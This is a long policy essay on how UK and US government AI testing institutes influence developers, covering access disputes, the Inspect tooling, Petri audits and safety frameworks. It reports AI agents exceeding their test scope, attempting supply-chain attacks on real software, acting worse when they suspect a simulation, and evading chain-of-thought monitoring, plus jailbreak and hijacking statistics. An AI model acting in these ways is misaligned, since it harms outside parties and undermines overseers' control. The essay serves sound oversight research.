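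Astra did worse than the older GPT-5.6 Sol in the institute's simulations, whereas OpenAI's own testing had found the opposite. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes an exercise with a tempting but forbidden target planted nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol went after the target in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI concluded that Astra was its best-aligned model so far, meaning the one most likely to act as its developers and users intend.

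Perhaps OpenAI's training taught Astra to avoid situations that resembled the company's tests, but this didn't carry over to a different situation. Or Astra may have noticed that the institute's environment was fake and behaved worse because it thought nobody could get hurt. The institute takes this second possibility seriously. It found that Astra frequently considered whether the environment was a simulation and sometimes correctly spotted errors in it. But the institute notes that models from other companies had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before taking forbidden actions in real incidents. Either way, OpenAI's own tests had missed this behavior, and finding such behavior is a large part of an independent tester's job.

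An effect on the release is much harder to find. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and launch for several weeks and paused some training for two weeks. *Path to Astra* attributes this to OpenAI's own assessment of the model's hacking ability and to the July incident in which the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. It does not mention a government test. OpenAI also launched Astra with a new monitor that can stop the model from taking unauthorized actions. This is a sensible defense against what the institute saw, but the company says it based the monitor on one it already used internally. A reader who knew only the order of events could easily credit the institute with both the delay and the monitor.

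The system card includes the institute's findings in its alignment section, but OpenAI does not attribute any change to them there or in the safeguards section. The shorter summary that most readers would see, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), omits the findings and describes Astra as better at staying within its authorized scope. On launch day, the public could learn the main result only by reading the very long system card. The institute's own account, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), appeared on September 28.

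The institute had slightly more visible success with a second set of tests. These examined whether people can monitor Astra by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. A model that can solve hard problems without writing anything down gives a monitor less to read. The institute estimated that Astra could solve mathematics problems of about 31 minutes' difficulty without written reasoning, compared with under 4 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI cites this result in its discussion of the problem and says it won't let its models become harder to monitor beyond some limit unless it has new ways to show that they are aligned. That counts as use, the second step of the ladder. The institute also reported that it had too little time to test how Astra's abilities would affect monitoring during longer tasks, and OpenAI released the model anyway.

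### The factor of 40

The UK institute's Frontier AI Trends Report, published in December 2025, contains the best-known figure on improving safeguards. The institute's experts needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one model, and more than 7 hours, roughly 40 times as long, in another model released six months later. This comparison covers only two models and one area of risk, so it doesn't show that AI safeguards in general became 40 times stronger. The testers still found universal jailbreaks in every system they examined.

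Hours of expert work are also an unstable measure of how strong a safeguard is. In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If attackers can automate the search, a safeguard that once took an expert a working day to break may then be broken with very little human effort, even though nobody has weakened it.

Even if the improvement were real and lasting, it wouldn't show that the institute caused it, because developers work on the same safeguards themselves. The institute contributed a dozen or so reports, while OpenAI says its own staff and other outside partners spent more than 5,000 hours testing its biological safeguards in 2025.

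OpenAI attributes a large safety improvement in Astra to new training against automated attackers. It tested its models, without the surrounding filters, on prompts designed to extract help with high-risk biology. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% of them and Astra refused 97.3%. The comparison favors Astra because OpenAI had chosen prompts that defeated its older models. An outsider who saw only the two percentages could just as plausibly have credited government testing for the gain.

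Selection is also a problem. A company that invites government testers in and gives them internal documents probably cares more about safeguards than one that doesn't, so we would expect its safeguards to improve faster even if the testers found nothing.

Companies could learn much about how government tests influence their models by checking their own records. When a government report arrives, the developer can look up whether its staff had already logged the flaw and, if so, when they planned to fix it. Publishing the share of reports that identified new flaws, even a year later, would help attackers little and would be a far better measure of influence than the factor of 40. OpenAI came close to disclosing this when it called the two flaws CAISI found novel.

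### Testing a model and testing its use

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that studies how AI affects society, has criticized the reliance on model testing for a different reason. It argues that testing a model by itself can't establish safety, because harm also depends on who uses the model, for what, and with what checks. A model might refuse every question about weapons and still do damage when a council uses it to sort housing applications. A laboratory test for jailbreaks would miss that damage because no jailbreak is involved.

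The testers' habit of removing safeguards widens the gap. On December 1, 2026, the UK institute (AISI) published results from a simulated company network in which it had planted no way in. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't reflect public use. They still help show how much depends on those safeguards, but not how often a customer could cause harm.

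Defenders of the institutes can reply that some of their tests do cover whole products. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent depended on how the product connected a model to a computer and to the user's accounts, and a test of the model alone would have missed it. OpenAI found the UK institute's tests of complete products especially useful because they exposed configuration gaps between parts that might each have worked properly. And for the most severe kinds of misuse, a government can't wait to see how people use a model. Testing one model before release also covers thousands of later products, which inspectors could not check one by one.

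This argument defends testing for weapons and hacking well, but it is weak when applied to everyday harm. The UK institute does study how people use AI. It has analyzed 177,000 tools for AI agents to see what tasks they perform, and examined whether chatbots misinform voters. But this research looks at systems that people already use, so a developer can't use it to learn before launch what a new model will do in a housing office.

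## Who decides whether public testers get the models

British law gives the UK institute no right to obtain a model before release, so it can test one only if the developer provides access. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, companies and governments agreed on government testing of new models. In April 2024, Politico reported that most of the leading developers had not given the institute access before release. Google DeepMind had allowed some early testing, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not.

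The AI Security Institute's own account of those months is more favorable. Its *Updates on AISI's work*, a dated list of posts, includes a February 2024 progress report in which the institute announced that it had begun testing models before release. Both accounts can be true, since the institute could have said this with early access to just one company's models.

Access later improved. In April 2024 the UK and US institutes agreed to test models jointly and share access to them, and by the end of the year they had examined Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. A year later the UK institute was studying an unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.5, and in May 2026 it announced a partnership with Microsoft. The trouble in 2024 was therefore a delay for Anthropic and OpenAI, but Meta doesn't appear in the institute's list.

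The list covers only tests that took place. An institute that needs to stay on good terms with developers is unlikely to publish cases where they refused it access, so outsiders can't work out what share of important new models it has received.

### What the agreements promise

The UK government set up the AI Safety Institute to do research. Its *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* said this work would inform policymakers and provide technical tools for regulation, which others would have to write and enforce. The institute, now the AI Security Institute, still describes its role this way. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on October 12, 2026, it said it was not seeking to impose requirements on developers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that only legislation could give it the power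 to demand a model.

Voluntary agreements mostly settle practical matters. Reich recalls that the American agreements governed how testers would get access to a model and when they and the developers would share information about the tests. The UK institute's partnership with Microsoft covers joint work on subjects including dangerous capabilities, safeguards and societal resilience.

An agreement of this kind can make testing much easier once both sides want it, but it can't guarantee that the institute will get the next model, or get it early enough to test it properly. A company that withholds a model breaks no law and can launch on schedule, and the institute has nobody to appeal to.

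This matters most for the models the institute most wants to test. In 2024 AISI said it had concentrated on systems likely to match or surpass the best existing ones. Developers guard those models most closely, and governments worry most about who else might get them. In a review of its first year, AISI also said it had put thousands of hours into building its tests. Much of that work loses its value if the institute can't get the newest models.

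The institute needs no permission to test open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. But it normally gets an open model on the same day as everyone else, including anyone who wants to misuse it, and by then the developer can't take the model back.

### The US center's three names

The American testers also started with voluntary access. In 2023 the Biden administration negotiated with the heads of the main AI companies for access to their models before release. Vice President Kamala Harris then announced at the Bletchley summit that the US would create an institute to run the tests.

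Reich worked at the institute from April 2024 to January 2025. He says that Congress never authorized it and that the Commerce Department paid for it with "couch change" from its own budget. He joked that one of his main qualifications was that Stanford University had lent him to the government for free.

The next administration can easily reshape an institute that exists by executive decision. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced plans to turn the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (NIST, 2025). The center would be the industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing and joint research. The innovation-policy group SSTI listed voluntary standards and voluntary agreements with developers among its tasks, so the center gained no power to require developers to provide their models.

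The old institute had concentrated on biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and other threats to national security, and Reich hoped this narrow focus would make it useful to any president. The new center kept those subjects. According to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, it was also to assess international competition in AI, evaluate the adoption of foreign systems, and work with defense and intelligence agencies. In line with this broader mandate, the center and the UK institute jointly tested the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, in July 2026 and found that it trailed the leading closed American models.

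The center then changed its name again. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that the order covers official documents and communications. The center's current name is in the title of NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The UK institute was already using that name on October 12, so the change probably came in the two weeks after the order.

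NIST's description of the center's role is almost word for word the one from 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The center's recent work also looks similar to its earlier work. NIST is taking comments until February 22, 2027 on draft guidance for measuring how much an AI system adds to what people can do, and the center has published practices for handling incidents during training and testing.

The official description may be incomplete. ABC News reported in November that the center's staff were answering to the White House and that the center had stopped publishing research. Draft guidance on how to test helps other testers, but the public can't learn from it what the center has found in any particular model.

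### White House approval

The center still had no statutory basis in the summer of 2026, but the White House had begun to control who could use the strongest models. Constantin (2026) described the change that July in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, relying on a CNBC report with two unnamed sources. Anthropic had been deciding on its own which organizations could use Mythos, its cybersecurity model, and OpenAI had run a similar program. Both companies now needed approval for their lists of partners under a government program called Gold Eagle. The White House said participation was voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

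That summer, the administration also banned exports of an earlier generation of Mythos after the Commerce Department raised concerns that users could get around the model's safeguards, according to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. The administration later restored access. The US center is part of the Commerce Department, so its testers may have found the weakness, but Jones doesn't say who did.

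A company has much more reason to act on a government tester's finding when the same government can delay its sales. In the earlier invented example, a company turned down a filter because it cost $8 million more than it was worth to the company. Suppose officials might respond by delaying approval of the model's customers for 30 days. At the same $2 million a day, the delay would cost $60 million, so even a 15% chance of it adds $9 million to the cost of refusing, and the company installs the filter. This works without a law on AI testing, and officials may not even have to state the threat.

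It is less clear whether this has worked on a real safeguard. The export ban would be excellent evidence of influence if Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards to get the ban lifted, but Jones reports only that access came back.

Officials can use this kind of pressure just as effectively for demands that have nothing to do with safety. A statute would normally set out what officials can ask for and on what grounds, and a company could challenge them in court. When approval is informal, the company may not know which objection it has to answer, and later officials may want something else.

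### The UK institute's own incident

While the White House was tightening restrictions on the models, the UK's AI Security Institute lost control of some of them during a test. The institute's *Incident Report* (August 2026) explains how AI agents came to take the 19 actions against outsiders described earlier.

The institute had set seven models a hacking challenge on simulated networks and run it 122 times. In 10 runs, an agent went beyond the exercise and acted on the live internet. Nine were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These counts don't give a reliable rate for Mythos 5, because the runs weren't independent. Later agents found and used things an earlier one had left behind. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe it had to go beyond its task to solve the challenge.

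In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected it. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but admitted that in several cases only an alert person had prevented it.

The institute's own choices contributed to the incident. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse, which was common practice for measuring a model's full capabilities. It hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone. It also had no system to monitor the evaluation in real time, so nobody noticed activity that began on July 25 until general security monitoring detected it on July 28. Staff then ended all the runs within an hour. The institute said open internet access had been an acceptable risk with weaker models, but conceded that it had been too slow to reconsider.

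The AI Security Institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and promised three changes: tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring, and evaluations designed on the assumption that a capable model may exceed its instructions. It also planned an independent review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported on October 1 that the institute had made the changes, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, and could resume most testing.

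Developers didn't publicly respond to the incident by refusing to send models, though it could easily have given them a reason to. OpenAI discussed it together with other incidents at outside testers and said they showed that companies and evaluators need to improve testing standards together. Within weeks, OpenAI let the institute test GPT-6 Astra. The AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), which presented the British analysis in October, says Anthropic did its own analysis of Mythos 5's behavior.

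Both companies had reasons to be forgiving. Their own models had misbehaved, and OpenAI had just had to explain how its agents broke into Hugging Face. The companies may have been less friendly to the institute in private.

### September and October 2026

In early September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, without giving it to the UK institute. This was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). In the same week, OpenAI released Astra, which the institute had tested.

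Anthropic gave no public reason for leaving the institute out, but the evidence suggests that the US government influenced the decision. The company announced that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of US organisations" and said it was working with the US government to extend access to other partners in the US and abroad. It had also developed one of the model's two access programs with the government. After the summer's export ban, Anthropic would have taken a considerable risk by sending a newer version of the same model to a foreign government without American approval.

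The July incident is a weaker explanation. It involved the previous Mythos model, and the institute had paused the tests that would have mattered most for a cybersecurity model. But OpenAI handed over Astra during the same pause, and the institute tested it in an environment isolated from real systems. Perhaps Anthropic was more cautious because its own model had caused most of the damage to the institute's reputation, though nothing the company has said supports this.

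On September 22, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, met Trump in New York that day and promised in a speech to the United Nations that Britain would work toward standards for developing the most capable AI securely.

Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with the UK institute until US agencies had reviewed them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. Politico treated Anthropic's handling of Mythos 5.1 as a sign that the company had complied.

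The three models launched on September 22 also seem to have been released without the usual British test. Kelly (2026) reported this three days later in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, but could not get either company to confirm it.

A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the models went to partners. "Because they're American companies," the official said, adding that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story, reported that the request came amid concern about increasingly capable models and recent incidents.

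The security argument has some merit. A model that finds unknown flaws in software is dangerous to anyone who hasn't repaired them yet, so a government might want its own agencies to test it first. But testing by an allied government, unlike a public release, adds to the danger only if the model or its findings leak, or if the testers lose control of it again. The official's claim about every new model is also hard to reconcile with Astra, unless US agencies had finished reviewing it before the British began.

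The American position then changed quickly. On October 4, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reported on a new task force under the Director of National Intelligence that also included the vice president and the treasury secretary. On October 9 the task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models. Two days later the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped its request and that American companies could again give the UK institute early access. The Reuters version of that story, published in the Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), called the reversal a softer stance on international safety work but gave no reason for it.

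Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, which is exactly the time between the Politico and Telegraph stories, so their figure measures how long the public knew about the request. The British testers had gone without Mythos 5.1 since the start of September, about three weeks before Politico's report, so the interruption for that model was probably more than twice as long.

It is impossible to say what harm, if any, the missed tests caused. The UK institute can still examine Opus 5.5, but customers already have the model, and any flaw found now has been open to attackers since September. If American agencies tested the same models thoroughly, they may have found everything the UK institute would have found. But the US center is much smaller, so it probably missed something.

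### Dependence on companies and ministers

An institute that relies on developers' goodwill for access to models has a reason to avoid criticising those developers publicly. When news broke that Anthropic had left the institute out, the Cabinet Office said only that it "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". With a legal right to the model, ministers could have said that they expected to receive it. Without that right, a public complaint might have made the next model harder to get.

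The institute has published blunter findings than this would suggest. In its incident report, it named Mythos 5 as the source of nearly all the unauthorized actions, even though it still needed Anthropic's cooperation at the time. Its September report on Astra was just as blunt.

The institute could still soften its scrutiny in ways outsiders can't see. It might wait longer to publish an awkward result, or accept a short testing period without complaint because asking for another month could annoy the company. It did say publicly that it had too little time to finish its work on monitoring Astra, which counts in its favor. But readers see only the reports it publishes, so they can't tell whether it holds others back. Publishing the dates when testers received each model and when they sent their findings to the developer would let outsiders check whether unfavorable results took longer to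 appear.

The evidence that politicians redirect the work is much stronger. The US center has had three names in three years, and its second mandate added competition with foreign AI to the tests it inherited. Some redirection is legitimate, since elected governments pay for the research and should have a say in its priorities. It becomes a problem when politicians have a stake in the results. The US center, which is responsible for assessing America's position against its rivals, found that a Chinese model trailed American ones, a result its political superiors would welcome. The finding may well be right, and it is easier to believe because the UK institute took part in the test and British testers had less reason to want that result.

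Britain has seen less of this so far. Reich regarded the UK institute's change of name from "Safety" to "Security" as little more than branding. But the institute is now moving to the Cabinet Office, and Burnham's promise at the United Nations has already given it a leading role in developing best practice for companies. Being close to the prime minister might help it when a developer or a foreign government refuses access, but it might also make an inconvenient finding harder to publish while the prime minister is seeking investment from the same companies.

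The September hold came from American politicians, and a British law might not have prevented it. Parliament could require a test before a company sells a model in Britain, but if the US government forbade the company to send the model, the company would have to stay out of the British market or defy the order. A legal right to test would be much more useful when a company is reluctant to share a model than when the White House forbids it to.

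Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute do more work that doesn't depend on early access. It could help British firms that check AI systems become trusted providers, and it could study ways to verify what AI developers and agents do. They think it could also act as an honest broker internationally, because neither of the AI superpowers created it. Such work would leave the institute less exposed the next time it is refused access. But the best-documented changes to models are the fixes that OpenAI and Anthropic described in September 2025, and those came from tests with privileged access. The institute would probably lose some of that influence if it moved its staff to other work.

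## Evaluation software and benchmarks released by governments

Government testers can also release their tools for free. A developer can then test an unreleased model in-house, so nobody has to negotiate access or wait for the White House. The main example is Inspect, a program for building and running tests of AI models. The UK institute released it in spring 2024 as open-source software, which anyone can use and modify.

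The software entrepreneur JJ Allaire developed Inspect during a sabbatical at the institute, according to *Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals* (Husain, 2025). The institute now develops it jointly with Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that Allaire founded.

### How a small evaluation works

The documentation, AISI's *Inspect*, includes a small hacking test called capture the flag, in which an AI agent has to find a secret piece of text hidden on a computer. The test has five parts:

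1. The dataset is a file of challenges. Each has a prompt and the hidden text, or flag, that counts as the right answer.
2. The solver is the method by which the model attempts the challenge. Here the model reasons, types a command, reads the result and repeats. It can submit an answer three times, and the run ends after 30 messages.
3. The sandbox is an isolated environment in which the commands run, so that they don't affect the tester's own machine.
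4. The scorer checks whether the submitted answer contains the flag.
5. The log keeps the transcript and the score, so the tester can look up why a run failed.

Inspect connects to more than 20 model providers, so a tester can repeat a test on another company's model by changing the model's name in one command.

Many answers are harder to score than a flag, which is either there or not. An older version of the documentation, also called *Inspect*, uses the Sally-Anne test, which checks whether a model can keep track of what different people believe. In one question, Noah leaves the patio, Hannah moves a sweater from a bucket to the pantry, and the model must say where Hannah will look for it. Models answer in sentences, so a second step uses a model to judge whether the answer means "pantry". In the current version, the model under test grades its own answers unless the tester chooses another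 grader, so a careless user could easily publish a score that a model gave itself.

### Cheaper tests

Apollo Research, an independent evaluator of AI models, switched to Inspect after a three-month trial, although it had already run tens of thousands of test samples on its own software. *Apollo is adopting Inspect* gives the arguments on both sides. Switching meant giving up control over the design, waiting for others to add features, and perhaps spending weeks converting old tests. But Apollo expected Inspect to gain features, such as secure sandboxes, that would have taken its own staff months to build. A common format would also spare Apollo from converting its tests into partners' formats, which it had found painful.

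Inspect is software for running tests, and a companion collection, Inspect Evals, provides ready-made ones. The UK institute launched the collection in November 2024 with two partners, one of which, Arcadia Impact, maintains it under contract. The collection grew from about 70 tests in mid-2025 to more than 200 a year later.

*Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes how volunteers add a published test to the repository. They rebuild the test over five weeks, then run leading models on it and check that the scores fall within 5% of the original results. Mismatches are fairly common because researchers often leave out the exact settings they used. To save money, volunteers often check only a sample of the questions, spending at most $100 or covering 10 to 20% of the data, so they might miss rare but important errors.

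In June 2026 the institute also published its Engineering Playbook, a guide to the infrastructure that supports its tests. AISI divides this into five layers: the testing framework, isolation of the models, controlled connections to the companies that provide them, the researchers' working platform, and enough computing power for the largest open-weight models. AISI suggests that other organizations could use the guide to build "their own AISI". About five weeks later, the institute lost control of its own test agents despite having good isolation software.

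Free tools reduce only the cost and delay terms of the decision rule, so they can't change a decision unless it was already close. Because months of engineering are a serious expense for a small evaluator but a trivial one for a leading developer, free software probably helps the organizations that check the largest developers more than it helps the developers themselves.

### Comparable results

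Shared software also helps people tell whether one model is really better or safer than another. Suppose two models answer the same 500 questions, and the first gets 400 right and the second 415. (These numbers are invented.) Their scores are 80% and 83%, with standard errors of about 1.79 and 1.68 percentage points. If the tester treats the two sets of answers as unrelated, the standard error of the difference is

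√(1.79² + 1.68²) ≈ 2.45 points

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from −1.8 to 7.8 points, so the second model's lead could be luck.

With both logs, the tester can compare the models question by question. Suppose only the second model is right on 25 questions, only the first is right on 10, and they do equally well on the other 465. The standard error of the average difference is then about 1.18 points, and the interval runs from 0.7 to 5.3, so the second model is probably better after all. Abbas and colleagues use this paired method because it removes the variation caused by differences in question difficulty. They warn that if a leaderboard shows only average scores, the differences behind its ranking can be noise.

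The same test can produce different scores if two testers set it up differently. In the summer of 2026, the AI Security Institute showed that letting agents use more computing power changes their measured ability and how fast the field appears to be advancing. A company that ended every hacking run after 30 messages could honestly report a lower score than an institute that allowed 300. Anyone comparing the two scores needs to know the settings each tester used.

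### Who uses Inspect

The US center is the best-documented government user of Inspect outside Britain. A member of the UK institute's technical staff wrote that the center had based its version of Cybench, a hacking benchmark, on the copy in Inspect Evals. The statement appeared in a September 2025 funding appeal on Manifund, a site where donors support projects, so its author was trying to help Inspect Evals. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes use Inspect.

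The nonprofit METR has built its own testing platform on Inspect and contributes code to it. The policy research organization RAND uses Inspect Evals, according to the appeal.

Academics have built new tools on Inspect. *BenchMarker* (2026) looks for flaws in multiple-choice tests, and *EvalSense* (2026) helps people design evaluations for specialist fields. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a technical report on the risks of leading models, used Inspect to test agents and OpenCompass for most of its other tests.

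AI developers are harder to count. According to AISI, more than 50 people or organizations, including leading AI companies, had contributed to Inspect by November 2024. The total had passed 240 by June 2026, but AISI doesn't say how many worked for developers. Contributing code is also weak evidence of interest in safety, since a company might just want Inspect to work with its models. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) called the institute's tools the most widely used government-backed ones in the world. This is weaker praise than it sounds, because Beaumont directs the institute and governments make few such tools.

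The public collections also include some tests that began at companies. AISI's *Evals*, a catalogue of tests that run on Inspect, includes OpenAI's test of freelance programming jobs and Meta's test of AI research skills. Both were useful to the companies that made them before anyone adapted them for Inspect.

### Evidence from Anthropic and xAI

The best evidence that a leading developer uses Inspect in its safety testing is Petri, a tool that Anthropic released in October 2025 and, according to The Decoder, built on Inspect. In a Petri test, one AI model simulates a situation for the model being tested, and another scores the transcript for problems such as deception or helping with harmful requests. Anthropic says Petri has been part of its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

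Publicly funded code supports a regular part of Anthropic's testing. Anthropic still chose what to test for, and without that code it would very likely have used other software to test for deception. The UK institute in turn made Petri a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs so that people will see its results as independent of any AI company.

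xAI, the developer of the Grok models, also built on Petri. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) announced an improved version in January. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), published in April, says the company audited its model with an internal tool built from that version. Some of the British institute's code may therefore have helped xAI assess its model without any contact between the institute and the company.

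The audit and other public tests gave mixed results. AgentHarm, which is also available in Inspect Evals, tests whether agents will carry out plainly malicious tasks such as fraud. AgentDojo measures how often hidden instructions can hijack an agent. The figures for Grok 4.1 on both tests come from xAI (2025), which reported results for two versions of the model.

| What the test measured | Grok 4.1 | Grok 4.20 |
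|---|---|---|
| Malicious agent tasks carried out (AgentHarm) | 14% and 4% | 30% |
| Successful hijacking attacks (AgentDojo) | 5% and 1% | 33% |
| Cooperation with misuse when the model's setup instructions encourage it (audit) | 20% | 32% |
| Cooperation with misuse in chat (audit) | 33% | 14% |
| Agreement with a user's delusions (audit) | 8% | 2% |

xAI changed the name of the AgentHarm measure between the two cards, so the first comparison may not be exact. But if the figures are even roughly comparable, the new model was much worse at refusing malicious agent tasks, and xAI released it anyway. The card says that Grok 4.20 refuses most such requests and that the company will keep exploring further protections, such as live monitoring. It attributes the greater risk from setup instructions to the model having become better at following them.

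xAI deserves some credit for publishing bad numbers, and the public knows about them partly because free tests exist. On the ladder of influence, though, this is use of the tools without a documented change in the model.

### What developers would have used instead

Developers had many alternatives to Inspect. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training language models, lists it alongside free tools from Stanford, Hugging Face, EleutherAI and others. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (2026) reports a search for popular testing software that was still in active development. The phrase "evaluation framework" alone turned up 39 tools, including Inspect.

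Without Inspect, then, most ordinary question-and-answer tests would still have been run with other software. The institute probably contributed more to tests of agents, which need sandboxes and many steps. This fits Apollo's reasons for switching and the technical report's use of Inspect only for agents.

A benchmark could influence developers more than a framework, because its makers choose which risk it measures. The UK institute has released several benchmarks, including RepliBench, which tests skills a model would need to copy itself without permission, and SandboxEscapeBench, which tests whether an agent can break out of its isolated environment. If developers that previously had no similar tests began reporting results on these, the institute would have changed what they test for. xAI's card doesn't report a RepliBench score, although the benchmark had been public for a year.

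### Limits of shared tools

A company can adopt Inspect and still dismiss the institute's findings, or use it only to make its models more capable. The catalogue includes a set of 1,000 programming tasks intended for training agents as well as testing them, and developers can also use a good test of hacking skill to measure progress in hacking.

Public tests also become less reliable over time, because questions and answers posted on the internet can end up in the data that companies use to train new models. Those models may then score well from memory. This exaggerates the risk on a test of dangerous knowledge, but it could make an unsafe model look safe on a test of refusals. Some tests in the catalogue avoid this by continually adding new questions or by altering old ones. Abbas and colleagues would like a trusted organization to hold private test sets, since there is no standard way to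 run a secret test without risking a leak.

The maintainers also worry that a shared collection could become a single point of failure. If hundreds of researchers run the same faulty test, they will all get the same wrong answer, and their agreement will look like confirmation. In the 2025 appeal, the maintainers said users had already complained about tests that crashed, badly configured tools, and models that cheated without anyone noticing. Staff at public institutes didn't trust the tests and were checking them themselves, so the collection saved less effort than intended.

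Fixing such problems takes steady funding. Arcadia had asked the UK institute to fund three full-time-equivalent staff on Inspect Evals, up from 1.5, but expected to receive £53,000 for three months, enough for 1.2. At that rate the contract would cost about £212,000 a year, or 0.3% of the institute's present annual budget. Arcadia raised the $50,000 it sought from private donors to cover the gap, but one donor wrote that a larger funder should take over in the long term. It is strange that Arcadia had to raise money this way for a collection used in government testing of the most advanced models.

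### Proof that a tool changed a release

To show that a free tool changed a release decision, a developer would need to publish a dated record. Before running the test, it would write down its planned release date and the score at which it would delay release. Afterwards, it would publish the result, the delay or new safeguard that followed, and the score from a second run. As with government reports, it would also need to state whether its own tests had already found the problem.

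Evidence from small developers might be easier to get. If a company with no testing team adopted Inspect and began testing for risks it used to ignore, that would be a change in practice even if the company delayed no releases. A researcher could look for such changes by comparing the system cards of several small companies before and after they adopted the software.

In its account of Petri, Anthropic doesn't name a release that the tool changed. xAI seems to come closer to showing such an effect in its card for Grok 4.20, though it doesn't say what software it used. After reporting the model's results on public tests of biological and chemical knowledge, xAI says it responded by introducing "initial mitigations", which are filters that block restricted questions. These results can't be why xAI first built a biology filter, because it had already reported an error rate for one in its Grok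 4.1 card five months earlier, but they may have persuaded the company to keep or improve it.

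## How public research enters standards, company policies and law

A written practice can affect every developer if companies adopt it in their own policies or lawmakers require it, whereas a government test usually changes one product at a time.

The practice that has spread furthest is for a developer to decide in advance which abilities would make a model too dangerous, and what it will do if a model turns out to have them. The idea came from a nonprofit, though governments did a great deal to spread it. Since 2023 it has entered company policies, a British government document, an international pledge, an EU code and a California law.

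### From London to Seoul

METR introduced the idea of frontier AI safety policies in 2023, and a company first tried one that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* on October 27, 2023, a few days before the Bletchley summit.

The British document covers nine processes. Many leading companies had already committed to six of them in July 2023, including outside testing, labels for AI-generated material, and protection of model weights, the files that make up a trained model. The government also suggested monitoring for misuse and auditing training data. The ninth, "responsible capability scaling", was essentially METR's idea. Officials wrote that they were describing available practices and not requiring any of them.

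The government itself mostly added detail and pressure. It recommended that companies define each danger threshold by specific, testable observations, so that different people with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed it. It also recommended that companies set an earlier warning level, and that they tell the government when a model crossed a threshold and again before release. The technology secretary had asked companies in September to publish their safety policies. They did so on the day the document appeared, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*.

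In May 2024, at a second summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. They promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. British officials had suggested that companies prepare to pause. The Seoul commitments were much firmer, with companies promising not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below their thresholds. The advice about informing governments became a weaker promise to share details with trusted outsiders "as appropriate".

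Timing is the best evidence that the pledge changed anything. Before Seoul, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks of this kind. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published theirs in February 2025, the month of the deadline, and by December METR counted twelve. Three rivals are unlikely to have picked the same month without the pledge, so it probably reached the third step of the ladder of influence, a changed procedure. But diplomacy deserves at least as much of the credit as research. Ten months after the deadline, eight of the 20 signers were still missing from METR's count.

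### Inside a safety framework

Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology and chemistry if it could give meaningful help to a novice trying to create a known threat. OpenAI commits to having strong safeguards in place before it releases such a model. A model reaches the "Critical" threshold if, for example, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI then requires safeguards even during development.

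Other companies set their thresholds differently. G42, a technology group from the United Arab Emirates, considers whether a model could help someone with only introductory experience of biology, whereas Anthropic's example is a person with an undergraduate science degree. Anthropic and Microsoft both use words like "significantly" and "meaningful", so two honest observers could easily disagree about whether a model had reached a threshold, a problem British officials had wanted to avoid. xAI commits itself to very little, because it describes thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize".

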